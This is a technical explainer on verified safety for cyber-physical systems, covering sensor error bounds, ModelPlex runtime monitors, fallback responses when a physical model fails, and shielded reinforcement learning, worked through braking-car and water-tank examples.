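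Filtering can reduce measurement error, but it adds delay. The average of the last five distance readings, taken 0.1 s apart, describes the car's position 0.2 s ago. At 20 m/s, this average overstates the distance by 4 m, far more than the noise it removes. Either the bound E must hold for the filtered value, or the model must include the delay.

### Errors in the ground-robot proofs

Mitsch and colleagues prove passive safety separately for three kinds of error:

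| Error | How the model describes it | Change to the robot's guard |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The reading is within a fixed distance of the true position | Add that distance |
| Speed | The reading is within a fixed amount of the true speed | Use the highest speed that fits the reading |
| Actuators | The real acceleration or braking is a fraction of the commanded value, between a known minimum and 1 | Assume full acceleration and the weakest braking |

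The actuator fraction stays constant during each stretch of motion but may then change, so the robot may accelerate on good ground and then brake on a slippery patch. For the braking car, a minimum fraction of 0.8 reduces the braking from 5 to 4 m/s² and gives the 53.015 m calculated earlier for wet brakes. Even at the minimum, the modelled robot begins to slow down the instant it receives the command, so this proof does not replace a model with lag.

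Three separate proofs also do not cover a robot that has all three errors at once, and adding up the margins can give too short a distance. For the braking car at 20 m/s, 0.3 s of lag adds 8.610 m and measurement error adds 1.751 m to the original 42.814 m, for a total of 53.175 m. But a car that is moving faster than its speedometer shows also travels further during the lag, so the correct distance is 53.301 m. The difference of about 13 cm is enough for an impact at more than 1 m/s.

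### Noise without a hard limit

All these proofs assume that the error has a maximum. Up to that maximum, the error may take any value in any cycle, so the proofs cover constant bias, slow drift and random noise. If the error has no maximum, no safety margin is enough in every case. Mitsch and Platzer state more generally that no guarantee is possible if the real system may deviate from the model without limit.

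Engineers often describe sensor noise with a Gaussian distribution, which sets no upper limit on the error. Suppose the error in d has a standard deviation of 0.1 m and the controller takes 36,000 readings an hour. On average, the sensor then overstates the distance by more than 0.3 m about 49 times an hour, by more than 0.5 m once in 97 hours, and by more than 0.6 m once in about 28,000 hours. These figures assume that the error remains Gaussian far into the tail, where there is little data to support that assumption. Real sensors also produce occasional large errors, such as those caused by reflections, that the distribution does not predict.

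Cutting the error distribution off at 0.5 m in the model makes the proof work, but a real sensor's error can still exceed 0.5 m. If the other assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees safety on journeys where every error stays within the bound, so the probability of a crash is at most the probability that some error exceeds it. Mitsch and colleagues note in a footnote that a probabilistic bound trades guaranteed safety for a probability of safety.

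Most violations of the bound are harmless because the car is usually far from the obstacle or not accelerating. Even in the worst case, a single distance reading whose error exceeds the bound by 10 cm leaves the car at most 10 cm less room than it needs to stop. If the next reading is good and the car brakes, it hits the obstacle at no more than 1 m/s. Repeated errors in the same direction are more dangerous because the car can lose more room in every cycle.

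For an analysis that includes probabilities, Mitsch and colleagues refer readers to stochastic differential dynamic logic. Its programs can choose between alternatives with stated probabilities, and random noise can act on the motion itself. Instead of proving that the car never crashes, the engineer proves an upper limit on the probability that it ever does. The main tool is a measure of danger f that is never negative and never rises on average. For such a measure,

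P(f ever reaches λ) ≤ f(start)/λ

If f is at least 1 in every unsafe state and starts at 0.001, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.1%.

To use this result, the engineer has to know the distribution of the noise, not just an interval that contains it. If the distribution is wrong, the limit is invalid. A control envelope also deliberately leaves choices open without assigning them probabilities, so it does not carry over directly. The robot proofs use intervals and make no probabilistic assumptions.

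### Learned perception

A neural network that estimates distance from camera images has no known maximum error. Prebet and colleagues' dL proof about highway driving avoids this difficulty because the neural network it covers chooses the car's acceleration and does not interpret images.

Formal work on learned perception has developed largely outside dL. One approach, taken in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), derives error bounds from a sample of test cases, with a statistical guarantee for new cases. The paper criticises an earlier method that replaces the vision system with a simpler approximation, because that method measures the approximation's accuracy without such a guarantee. Another approach uses perception contracts, which specify the errors the rest of the system can tolerate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) draws on this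 work.

Either kind of bound could serve as E in the braking car's guard, but a statistical bound can fail often because a car takes so many readings. If an engineer tests the network on 999 images and sets E to the largest error, the error on a new, comparable image will be within E with an average probability of at least 99.9%. At 36,000 images an hour, that allows an average of up to 36 violations an hour. The violations are also likely to come in runs, because a network that makes a large error on a white lorry against a bright sky will probably make it again a tenth of a second later.

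A network can also miss the obstacle completely and report a clear road. No realistic value of E covers this error, so the engineer has to model a missed detection as a separate event and limit how long it can last. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s when the detections end, and it accelerates fully through one second of missed detections and the 0.1 s cycle that follows, it needs about 72.5 m from that point to stop.

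## Monitor whether the machine still fits the model

Engineers set the bounds on braking, delay and sensor error before a car goes into service, but brakes wear, sensors slip out of alignment and roads ice over. Mitsch and Platzer introduced ModelPlex in 2014, and extended it in 2016, to detect such changes while the machine runs. ModelPlex derives runtime checks from a verified model by proof. The safety theorem applies to a run as long as the run passes these checks.

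### Obvious monitors and why they fail

The simplest monitor would check the safety condition, which is d ≥ 0 for the braking car. An alarm would then mean that the car has already hit the obstacle. Ordinary software can often stop and recover when a check fails, but braking after this alarm is too late to prevent the collision.

The loop invariant, d ≥ v²/(2B), fails before the crash, but by then the proof no longer covers the car, and full braking at B comes too late. Mitsch and Platzer add that the invariant only describes what the model preserves. It can stay true for a long time on a machine that has stopped behaving like the model.

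Suppose the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, and the car starts braking at 20 m/s, 60 m from an obstacle. It stops after 50 m, and the invariant holds throughout, so a monitor that checks it never raises an alarm. On the next trip, the car starts braking at the same speed, 45 m from the obstacle. The invariant holds for the first 25 m of braking. When it fails, the car is 20 m from the obstacle but needs 25 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s.

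The mismatch was detectable in the first tenth of a second of the first stop, when the speed fell by 0.4 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. To detect it, a monitor has to compare the change between two readings with the changes the model allows.

### Deriving a monitor for a water tank

Mitsch and Platzer explain the method with a tank that must not overflow. The tank contains x litres and has a capacity of m litres. Its controller sets the net flow f in litres per second, and a negative flow drains the tank.

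```
(
  f := *;  ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T);
  t := 0;
  { x' = f, t' = 1  &  x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T }
)*
```

The upper limit on f is the flow that would exactly fill the tank in T seconds. If the level starts between 0 and m, it stays there, and KeYmaera X can prove this.

Let x, f and t be the old readings and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ the new ones. With the program abbreviated to `tank`, the model could have produced the change if

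`⟨tank⟩`(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

The diamond means that at least one run from the old state ends in the new one. This formula is already a perfect monitor, but a computer could hardly evaluate it in every cycle, because it contains a loop, an arbitrary choice and a differential equation. ModelPlex uses proof to remove all three in advance.

Deriving the monitor starts with removing the loop from the model, because checking compliance one cycle at a time is enough. This makes the monitor slightly stricter, since it rejects changes that would take the model two cycles.

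The proof then reaches the choice of flow and the test after it. Under a diamond, the choice becomes "there is an f" instead of "for all f", and the test becomes a requirement instead of an assumption:

∃f (−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T ∧ `⟨t := 0; motion⟩`(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺))

Next, the solution of the differential equation replaces the equation. After s seconds the level is x + fs and the clock shows s. So there must be a duration s ≥ 0 for which

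x⁺ = x + fs,  f⁺ = f,  t⁺ = s

and the evolution domain must hold all the way, which means x + fr ≥ 0 and r ≤ T for every r between 0 and s.

The readings themselves supply the unknown flow and duration, f⁺ and t⁺. Only the phrase "for every r" is left. The level changes along a straight line, so it is never negative if it is not negative at either end. Quantifier elimination finds this simplification automatically, and the result is plain arithmetic:

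−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/T  ∧  x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺  ∧  x ≥ 0  ∧  x + f⁺t⁺ ≥ 0  ∧  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T

The original diamond formula is not valid, because some pairs of readings do not fit the model. The proof attempt therefore leaves conditions that the prover cannot establish in advance, and these conditions serve as the monitor.

Someone writing the monitor by hand could easily get it wrong. They might turn the statement `t := 0` into the check t⁺ = 0, which would fail whenever any time had passed. They might also forget that the evolution domain must hold at both the start and end of the motion.

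Let m = 1 litre, T = 2 s and x = 0.4 litres, so the highest permitted flow is 0.3 litres per second. If the controller chooses 0.2 litres per second and the level after two seconds is 0.8 litres, every condition holds and the readings pass. If the level is 0.9 litres, the readings fail because the model predicts 0.8. The tank still has room, so the safety condition and the invariant both hold, but water is entering 0.05 litres per second faster than the controller ordered.

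The same steps applied to the braking car give

v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺  and  d⁺ = d − vt⁺ − a⁺(t⁺)²/2

together with the conditions on the controller, the clock and the sign of the speed. If the car brakes from 20 m/s at a distance of 45 m, the model predicts 19.5 m/s and 43.025 m after 0.1 s. With the weak brakes, the true values are 19.6 m/s and 43.020 m. The distance is off by only 5 mm, so in a single cycle the speed sensor is far more likely to reveal the fault.

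### Model, controller and prediction monitors

The formula above is a model monitor. Each time new readings arrive, it runs before the controller and compares them with the readings from the previous cycle. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the first state met the starting condition and every consecutive pair of readings since then has passed, the current state satisfies both the safety condition and the invariant. The model monitor does not check the starting condition, so someone has to check it when the system takes over.

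A controller monitor runs after the controller has chosen an action and before the command reaches the actuators. It compares the state before the choice with the state after it. Its condition, for an evolution domain H, is

`⟨control⟩`(the variables take their new values ∧ H)

The prover derives the check by skipping the motion, which the model allows to last zero seconds. For the tank, the check is −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/T and x ≥ 0. By the theorem behind this check, if the invariant held before the choice and the check passes, then the verified controller could have made the same choice, the invariant still holds, and the modelled motion can begin.

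Controller monitors resemble the older Simplex architecture, in which a trusted controller takes over when an experimental one misbehaves. ModelPlex derives the switching condition from the proof and adds a check that the physical system still behaves as modeled. A controller monitor alone would not detect the unexplained inflow, because the controller was working correctly.

Mitsch and Platzer ran both monitors in a simulation of the tank with a two-second cycle. At 4 s the controller requested an unsafe inflow. The controller monitor rejected the request, and the fallback action drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 s they added an inflow of 0.05 litres per second that was not in the model. The model monitor detected it at 14 s, when there was still enough room for the fallback action to keep the tank safe.

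If the tank had less room left, with the level at 0.4 litres, and the controller chose the highest permitted flow of 0.3, the same disturbance would raise the level to 1.1 litres within one cycle. The controller monitor would accept that flow, and the model monitor would raise an alarm only after the tank had overflowed.

A prediction monitor prevents this by checking the chosen action against a range of possible deviations. Let J be the invariant, and let the disturbed motion allow any rate of change that stays within δ of the modelled one:

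f − δ ≤ x' ≤ f + δ

The monitor's condition is then

`⟨control⟩`(the variables take their new values ∧ H ∧ `[disturbed motion]` J)

The box inside the diamond requires J to hold after every disturbed motion of up to T seconds. For the tank, this lowers the highest permitted flow to (m − x)/T − δ. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.25 litres per second when the tank holds 0.4 litres, and at that flow the worst disturbance fills the tank to the brim without overflowing it. The theorem covers every moment until the next cycle, including those between readings.

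This guarantee needs a known bound on the deviation. Without one, the level could rise from 0.4 to 1.2 litres and fall back to 0.8 between two readings, and the model monitor would pass both. Checking the current readings also couldn't rule out an overflow before the next cycle, because the inflow might suddenly become arbitrarily large. Mitsch and Platzer point to a more general result that samples alone cannot determine which states a system can reach, even approximately, unless its rates of change are bounded. Without a known bound, the monitors still correctly detect deviations when they sample, but the fallback action might not keep the system safe.

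A prediction monitor predicts only one cycle ahead, so it is a poor remedy for a lasting fault. At 20 m/s, a car whose brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5 loses about 0.4 m of spare room in one cycle, but it needs 10 m more to stop. For such brakes, using the worst-case constant B = 4 in the model is still the better repair.

### Why an exact monitor rejects real readings

The tank's model monitor requires x⁺ to equal x + f⁺t⁺ exactly. If the model predicts 0.8 litres and the sensor shows 0.801, the check fails. Real readings almost never match a prediction to the last digit, so the monitor would trigger the fallback action in nearly every cycle.

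One solution is to include the expected disturbances in the model and prove safety again. Mitsch and Platzer do this for a tank whose level sensor has an error of up to u, whose clock may run slow by a fraction c, and whose inflow may exceed the command by a factor of up to k. For a level reading x̂, the highest permitted flow becomes

(1 − c)(m − x̂ − u)/(kT)

If the sensor can be off by 0.02 litres, the clock can run up to 5% slow and the inflow can be up to 10% too high, the flow limit at a reading of 0.4 litres falls from 0.3 to about 0.25 litres per second. The monitor then checks whether some average flow and average clock rate within these bounds could have produced the readings. It can use averages because a fluctuating disturbance brings the tank to the same level as a constant one with the same average.

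Another solution uses the region defined by the differential invariants in a safety proof. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) replace the differential equation with a jump to any point in this region and derive the monitor from the result. They developed the technique for equations without a usable solution, but it also makes the monitor less strict.

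While the car brakes, a suitable region consists of the states in which its spare room has not shrunk:

d⁺ − (v⁺)²/(2B) ≥ d − v²/(2B)

At a speed of 20 m/s and a distance of 45 m, the spare room is 5 m. If the brakes deliver 6 m/s², the spare room grows to 5.394 m in 0.1 s, so the readings pass. The exact monitor would reject these readings, although stronger brakes are harmless here. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s², the spare room falls to 4.604 m over the same interval, and the readings fail.

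The theorem as printed requires only that the motion stay in the region, but its proof also relies on the region being small enough to guarantee the invariant by itself. The set of all states, for instance, meets the printed condition because no motion leaves it, but a monitor derived from that set would accept everything. An assessor should therefore check the second condition separately.

A region can also be small enough for the proof but too large to give an early warning. In the tank, one such region lies below the straight line from the current level to m at time T. It includes the suspicious reading of 0.9 litres, and at the end of a full cycle it excludes only levels above m, so the monitor then checks only the safety condition. The narrower region x⁺ ≤ x + f⁺t⁺ excludes 0.9 litres but still allows for a leaking tank.

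Some regions do not loosen the monitor enough. In the 2018 paper's main example, one aircraft circles to avoid another, and the safety proof uses quantities that stay constant during the manoeuvre. The resulting monitor still contains exact equations, so it rejects noisy readings.

### Sensor error and hidden values

A 0.3 m/s error in the speed reading changes the calculated braking distance at 20 m/s by about 1.2 m. The weak brakes reduce the spare room by only 0.4 m per cycle, so sensor error can easily hide them or make good brakes look weak.

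Hidden actuator errors are the simpler case. Suppose the car's real acceleration can differ from the commanded value by up to 0.5 m/s², and no sensor measures it. Mitsch and Platzer let the monitor accept a reading if *some* acceleration within that bound could have produced it. After 0.1 s of braking at a commanded 5 m/s² from 20 m/s, the monitor accepts any speed from 19.45 to 19.55 m/s and rejects 19.6 m/s. They prove that such a monitor preserves the invariant as long as the hidden value does not appear in the invariant.

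Sensor error affects both the old reading and the new one. Let y be a true value, ŷ its reading and Δ the largest possible error. The monitor's condition becomes

∃y (ŷ − Δ ≤ y ≤ ŷ + Δ ∧ `⟨cycle⟩` ∃y⁺ (the new readings match))

where the cycle ends with a new measurement, again within Δ of the true value. The readings pass if the model connects some possible old value with some possible new one.

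Finding one harmless explanation would not normally show that the car is safe, because the true explanation might be different. The offline proof must therefore show that the controller preserves the invariant for *every* true value within Δ of the reading, as the cautious guard with E and F does for the car. If the proof shows this and the readings pass, the true state satisfies the invariant.

The theorem assumes that the sensor's error never exceeds Δ and that the model places measurement at the end of each cycle. The ground-robot proofs place it at the start, but Mitsch and Platzer prove that the two forms preserve the same invariants, so the engineer does not have to repeat the safety proof.

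#### Slow drift

A monitor that compares only two consecutive readings at a time can miss a mismatch with the model that builds up over several readings. Suppose the model assumes that another aircraft flies at a constant speed and that the sensor's error is at most 0.1, and four readings in a row are 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74. Two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2, so each step of 0.08 passes. But no constant speed is within 0.1 of both 0.50 and 0.74.

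Over n cycles, the true value can drift up to 2Δ(n + 1) away from the model's prediction without an alarm. To detect the drift earlier, Mitsch and Platzer add a rolling estimate, which keeps only the range of true values that fits all readings so far:

| Reading | Range from this reading | Range from all readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
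| 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.84 | Empty |

An empty range triggers the alarm. If the measured quantity changes, as a braking car's speed does, the monitor shifts the range by the predicted change before adding the next reading.

If the car brakes at 4 m/s², its speed departs from the prediction by another 0.1 m/s in every cycle. Each speed reading can be off by up to 0.3 m/s, so a pairwise monitor has to let the change between two readings differ from the prediction by up to 0.6 m/s. If the sensor's error is constant, this monitor never raises an alarm about the speed. A rolling monitor raises one after 0.7 s if the readings are exact, and after 1.3 s if the errors mask the fault as much as possible. For the car that started braking at 45 m, the invariant fails after about 1.5 s, so in the worst case the rolling monitor's alarm comes only about 0.2 s earlier.

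Mitsch and Platzer tested their monitors in simulations with random actuator disturbances. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With sensor error, 94% of the steps the water tank's monitor accepted complied with the model, and the monitor accepted 93% of the compliant steps. A missed disturbance does not by itself break the safety guarantee, because the controller allows for every true value that fits the sensor reading.

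### Size and cost of the monitors

For the 2016 article, Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for a water tank and four published models of vehicles. They used an older prototype and a new one in KeYmaera X. The table gives the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in each monitor. A dash means the article reports no result.

| System | Controller monitor, KeYmaera X | Controller monitor, older prototype | Model monitor, older prototype |
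|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 78 | 84 | 1,111 |
| Ground robot | 108 | 121 | – |
| Motorway speed limits | 163 | 2,452 | 19,850 |
| European train control | – | 153 | – |

KeYmaera X derived its controller monitors automatically, taking between 0.3 and 23.4 seconds for each. The older prototype split the proof into many branches and repeated similar conditions in each, which made some monitors very long. It also needed a separate program to simplify the monitors and a second proof that the simplified versions were correct. KeYmaera X makes all its changes within one proof.

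A computer evaluates a monitor in time proportional to its length, so long monitors can still be practical. They are hard for a person to review, however, and the proof of correctness matters more as a result. (Computers also round numbers, which the code has to take into account.)

Prediction monitors were less developed. The article gives the size of only one, a 43-operator monitor for the water tank. KeYmaera X could not yet derive prediction monitors, nor could it derive model monitors for arbitrary differential equations.

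Sensor error makes monitors longer because the prover has to eliminate the hidden values. In the 2018 evaluation, the model monitor with sensor error had 100 operators for the water tank, 206 for train control and 10,980 for the ground robot. The ground robot's monitor was so long partly because simplification timed out after two minutes.

### How often the monitors fired on a simulated car

The monitors in the 2016 article ran only on the simulated tank, so the article does not show how often they would interrupt a vehicle. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues measured this for a car in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019), using AirSim, a driving simulator with more detailed physics than their model.

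Their car follows waypoints joined by straight lines and circular arcs. The model describes each waypoint from the car's point of view, with x metres ahead and y metres to the left:

x' = v(ky − 1),  y' = −vkx,  v' = a

Here k is the curvature of the path. No real car follows an arc perfectly, so the model widens each arc into a band with a tolerance ε. The car is in the band if

|k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε

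The safety theorem guarantees that the car's speed is within a waypoint's limits whenever the car is within ε of that waypoint. Bohrer and colleagues also prove that the car can always reach its waypoint if it is moving forward and has not already passed it. Neither result rules out collisions, so the planner has to choose waypoints and speed limits that keep the car clear of obstacles.

The controller monitor checked the chosen curvature and acceleration. The plant monitor checked whether the car was still in the region from the safety proof, which includes the band and the speeds from which it could still meet the limits. With ε set to 1 m, Bohrer and colleagues tested a controller that switched between hard left and hard right, three versions of a smoother proportional-derivative (PD) controller, and amateur human drivers. Each cell gives the failure rate of the controller monitor, then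 that of the plant monitor:

| Track | Hard left or right | PD 1 | PD 2 | PD 3 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | 0.5%, 36.8% | 0.1%, 8.2% | 0.1%, 8.5% | 0.2%, 14% | 1.1%, 41.3% |
| Tight turns | 1.0%, 18.6% | 1.0%, 4.0% | 1.1%, 6.8% | 4.7%, 11% | 3.6%, 21.1% |
| Wide curves at high speed | Did not finish | 0.2%, 66% | 0.2%, 66% | 0.2%, 66% | 0.3%, 48% |

The controllers rarely chose a forbidden action. Plant monitor checks failed much more often, which Bohrer and colleagues attribute to the simulator's more complex physics. Rough steering and high speed made these failures more frequent. On the medium turns, PD 1 drove at 6.3 m/s and had a plant failure rate of 8.2%, while PD 3 drove at 12.6 m/s and had a rate of 14%. On the fast track, where the cars averaged about 29 m/s, they strayed too far from the planned curves.

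Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the model's assumptions hold in practice, with a trade-off between compliance and performance. The results support that conclusion for PD 1 on the two slower tracks, where both monitors passed in more than 90% of checks. On the fast track, the plant monitor failed in two thirds of checks for every controller that finished, so the theorem did not apply most of the time. No safety violations occurred on any track, but the proof does not explain why the system stayed safe while the plant monitor was failing.

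A larger tolerance would mean fewer alarms, but the planner would have to keep a wider band free of obstacles. The study also assumes perfect sensing. On a real car, sensor error would use up part of the 1 m tolerance, leaving less for imperfect steering.

### Later work

Ishii adapted this waypoint model for the Autoware study and proved it again in KeYmaera X. Ishii calls the approach a manual implementation of ModelPlex. Ishii wrote the checks by hand and ran them only after each drive, so a failed check could not trigger a fallback action. According to Ishii, earlier applications of ModelPlex to autonomous vehicles had used only simple simulators and no practical self-driving software.

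The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large AI models to help engineers turn formal requirements into monitors, without having to trust the AI models. For each monitor, engineers would have to determine which quantities are observable, how much history to keep and how to represent uncertainty. The agenda notes that the formal model alone cannot supply every threshold. Engineers would have to get some from tests, as they do for the prediction monitor's bound δ.

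## Decide what happens when the model turns out wrong

A runtime monitor can raise two kinds of alarm, which call for different responses. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes ground-robot software that handles both. If the controller monitor rejects an action, the software substitutes a fallback action and continues running. Bohrer and colleagues prove that the fallback passes the controller monitor in every state that satisfies the loop invariant. The physics still fits the model, so the safety theorem still applies after the substitution.

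If the plant monitor rejects a reading, the software leaves the control loop and passes control to recovery code that nobody has verified. Any proof about that code would rely on the differential equations, which no longer match the readings. Bohrer and colleagues describe control after this point as a best effort.

### The braking car on ice

Suppose the running example's car drives onto ice, where its brakes deliver 1 m/s² instead of 5. It is moving at a steady 20 m/s, so its motion still fits the model. At 45 m from the obstacle, the controller brakes. After 0.1 s the speed should be 19.5 m/s, but it is 19.9 m/s, and the plant monitor raises the alarm. The obstacle is now 43.005 m away, and the car needs about 198 m to stop. Even with full braking, it hits the obstacle at 17.6 m/s.

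The alarm could not have come earlier, because nothing before the first weak braking cycle distinguished ice from dry road. Braking may still be the best action available, but no theorem supports it. The controller monitor is also misleading now, because its guard still uses B = 5. It requires only 42.401 m at 19.9 m/s, so it would allow the car to accelerate again.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that detecting an anomaly doesn't help if the response comes too late for safe intervention. It recommends specifying, for each monitored assumption, the signal, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the event. On the ice, the controller braked 155 m past the last point at which it could have stopped in time.

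### Responses to prepare in advance

Engineers can reserve a margin for deviations whose size they can bound. This works well for slightly worn brakes, but covering ice requires a large margin. With B = 1 in the guard, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 206.03 m of room ahead before it may accelerate, even on a dry day.

They can also prove a second fallback safe under weaker assumptions. It helps only if its starting condition holds when the alarm arrives, which rules out another braking fallback here. Steering might work. If the icy tyres can accelerate the car sideways at 1 m/s², the car can move about 2.3 m to the side before it reaches the obstacle, which may be enough to pass it. A proof of this manoeuvre would need a two-dimensional model and a free lane. The main controller would also have to keep that lane available throughout the journey, because the alarm could come at any time.

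The manufacturer could avoid the problem by restricting the conditions in which the car operates. It could forbid driving in freezing weather, or limit the speed to 8.9 m/s, at which the original 42.814 m is enough even with B = 1. The car must be able to check that it meets the restriction before it needs to brake, for instance by measuring the road temperature.

Handing control to a person works only if that person is ready, has time to act and can do something useful. On the ice, the driver has about 2.3 s between the alarm and the impact, and can only use the same weak brakes. Handover is better suited to gradual changes, such as brake wear. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists frequent interventions by a safety filter as one sign that margins are shrinking, even if no single intervention is a failure.

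Shutdown is an option if the machine can still stop and is safe once stopped. A slow warehouse robot can usually cut its motors and wait for help, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight because its wings produce enough lift only above a certain airspeed. Its fallback has to be a motion it can sustain, such as level flight or circling, followed by a landing.

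### Freeing a learning controller

Each of these responses requires someone to anticipate the failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) instead lets a learning controller look for a response. Its method, justified speculative control, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. In every cycle, the model monitor checks whether the latest change of state fits the model. If it does, the learner may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. If not, the learner may choose any action.

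Fulton and Platzer prove that the learner visits only safe states, even during training, if the model is accurate. The theorem does not cover the free choices. In slides also called *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Platzer and Fulton justify these choices with the example of a car whose model predicts that an action will take it safely past an obstacle, when in reality the action leads to a crash. Once the model is wrong, restricting the car to actions the model classifies as safe may cause the accident. The car on ice is similar, since its old guard permits acceleration.

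Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control that follows another car. After training, they ran the learned controller from every starting state in which a crash was avoidable. They then repeated the experiment with an error outside the model, a sudden two-unit jump in the distance between the cars, with a probability of 5%. The table gives the number of starting states with each outcome after 100,000 training steps:

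| Environment | Learner | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Fits the model | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Sudden jumps | Justified speculative control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Sudden jumps | Ordinary | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The constraint prevented nearly all crashes, but the car lost the car in front from about 96% of starting states. Another variant rewarded the learner for returning to states that fit the model. When jumps had a 50% probability, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

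These results show that the constraint is useful, but they do not show that removing it helps. Testing that would have required a third controller that brakes fully whenever the model monitor fails. A sudden jump is also a mild test, because the physics fits the model again right after it.

One objection is that the method removes the constraint when the learner is least prepared to act without it. A learner trained almost entirely on dry roads has little basis for choosing an action on ice. The model's failure is a reason to distrust the old constraint, but it doesn't show that the learner will act safely. Fulton and Platzer suggest combining their method with other approaches that make more robust decisions after the alarm.

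False alarms make the objection more serious, because here they remove the protection, whereas in most systems they cause needless braking. The method assumes that the learner observes the complete state exactly, and *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as unrealistic for robots that rely on imperfect vision. An exact monitor rejects almost every noisy reading, so the learner would be unconstrained almost all the time.

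The algorithm also checks only the latest cycle. If the car on ice reacts to the alarm by coasting for 0.1 s, its motion fits the model again, and the old constraint, with B = 5, applies again.

### Keeping several candidate models

In a later paper, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start with a list of candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The controller may take only actions that are safe under every model still on the list. Whenever an observation contradicts a model, the algorithm permanently removes that model from the list.

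For the braking car, the list of models could contain a dry road with B = 5, a wet road with B = 3 and an icy road with B = 1. At 20 m/s, their guards require 42.814 m, 70.017 m and 206.03 m. The car has to obey the strictest guard, so at first it may accelerate only if 206.03 m is clear. If it then brakes fully for 0.1 s and loses 0.5 m/s, the readings rule out the wet and icy models, and the distance required at 20 m/s falls to 42.814 m.

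One version of the algorithm looks for such experiments that are safe under every remaining candidate. Fulton and Platzer prove that if a safe distinguishing action is always available for every wrong candidate, the probability that a wrong candidate remains tends to zero. But braking gently at 0.5 m/s² would give no information about the road, because all three models predict the same result.

Some models on the list can be generated instead of written by hand. Fulton and Platzer describe automatic updates that change a model and its proof together. One update adds a disturbance term to the equations and adjusts the controller's guards to match, which is one way to build the reserved margin. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle.

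In a cruise-control simulation, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than justified speculative control. It also earned more reward.

#### If no candidate is right

The safety theorem assumes that one of the candidate models is accurate. Observations never refute that model, so it stays on the list, and every action the controller takes is safe under it. The simulation met this assumption.

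Suppose the list contains only B = 5, 4 and 3, and the car reaches ice at 20 m/s with 70.017 m clear. While it cruises, no reading contradicts any candidate. The first full braking cycle then refutes all three, but by then the car is far too close to stop. The published algorithm allows any action that is safe under every remaining model. With no models left, every action meets this condition, just as a box formula is true of a program without runs. The controller is then as free as under justified speculative control, so an engineer should specify separately what happens when the list is empty.

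The theorem can also fail because the road changes. If the car rules out ice at the start of a journey, the icy model is no longer on the list when the car reaches a frozen bridge. For journeys with several stages, such as a junction followed by a pedestrian crossing, Fulton and Platzer restore the full list between stages. This is safe only if the car's state at that point is a permitted starting state for every model. With the icy model on the list, a car at 20 m/s would need 200 m of clear road ahead each time the list is restored.

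### Learning a range instead of choosing from a list

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with bounds on unknown quantities. In one of its train models, a commanded acceleration u produces the real acceleration θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The guard is based on the weakest braking that fits the current bounds. As measurements tighten the bounds, the train may drive less cautiously.

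The method can handle Gaussian noise by accepting a small probability that a bound is wrong. Each statistical estimate uses up part of a fixed total risk. Suppose a car measures its deceleration under full braking with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the bound from an estimate is wrong. A single reading of 5 m/s² then gives a lower bound of only about 2.6 m/s². Twenty-five independent readings with an average of 5 m/s² give a lower bound of about 4.5 m/s².

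The software must select which readings to combine before it has their values, or it could keep the favourable ones and discard the rest. It also must not reuse a reading in a later control cycle, because earlier readings influence where the machine goes next.

Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the risk budget. The theorem assumes that the equations are right for some fixed values of the unknowns and that the noise has the stated distribution. A road that turns icy halfway through the journey violates the first assumption. Another of their models allows an unknown track slope to vary with position, but only up to a known amount per metre. Road grip could be modelled the same way, but it can change abruptly at the edge of an ice patch.

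In simulations of trains, a robot and an aircraft, the shielded learners never crashed. Learners without a shield crashed between 94 and 987 times on average during training, depending on the task. In every task, learners with the adaptive shield also earned more reward than those with a fixed-bound shield. In the aircraft task, the controller treats an approaching aircraft as hostile until observations show that it complies with the collision avoidance system, and only then uses gentler manoeuvres. All these environments satisfied the theorem's assumptions, so the results do not show how well the shield works when the model is wrong.

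### Confidence that the assumptions hold

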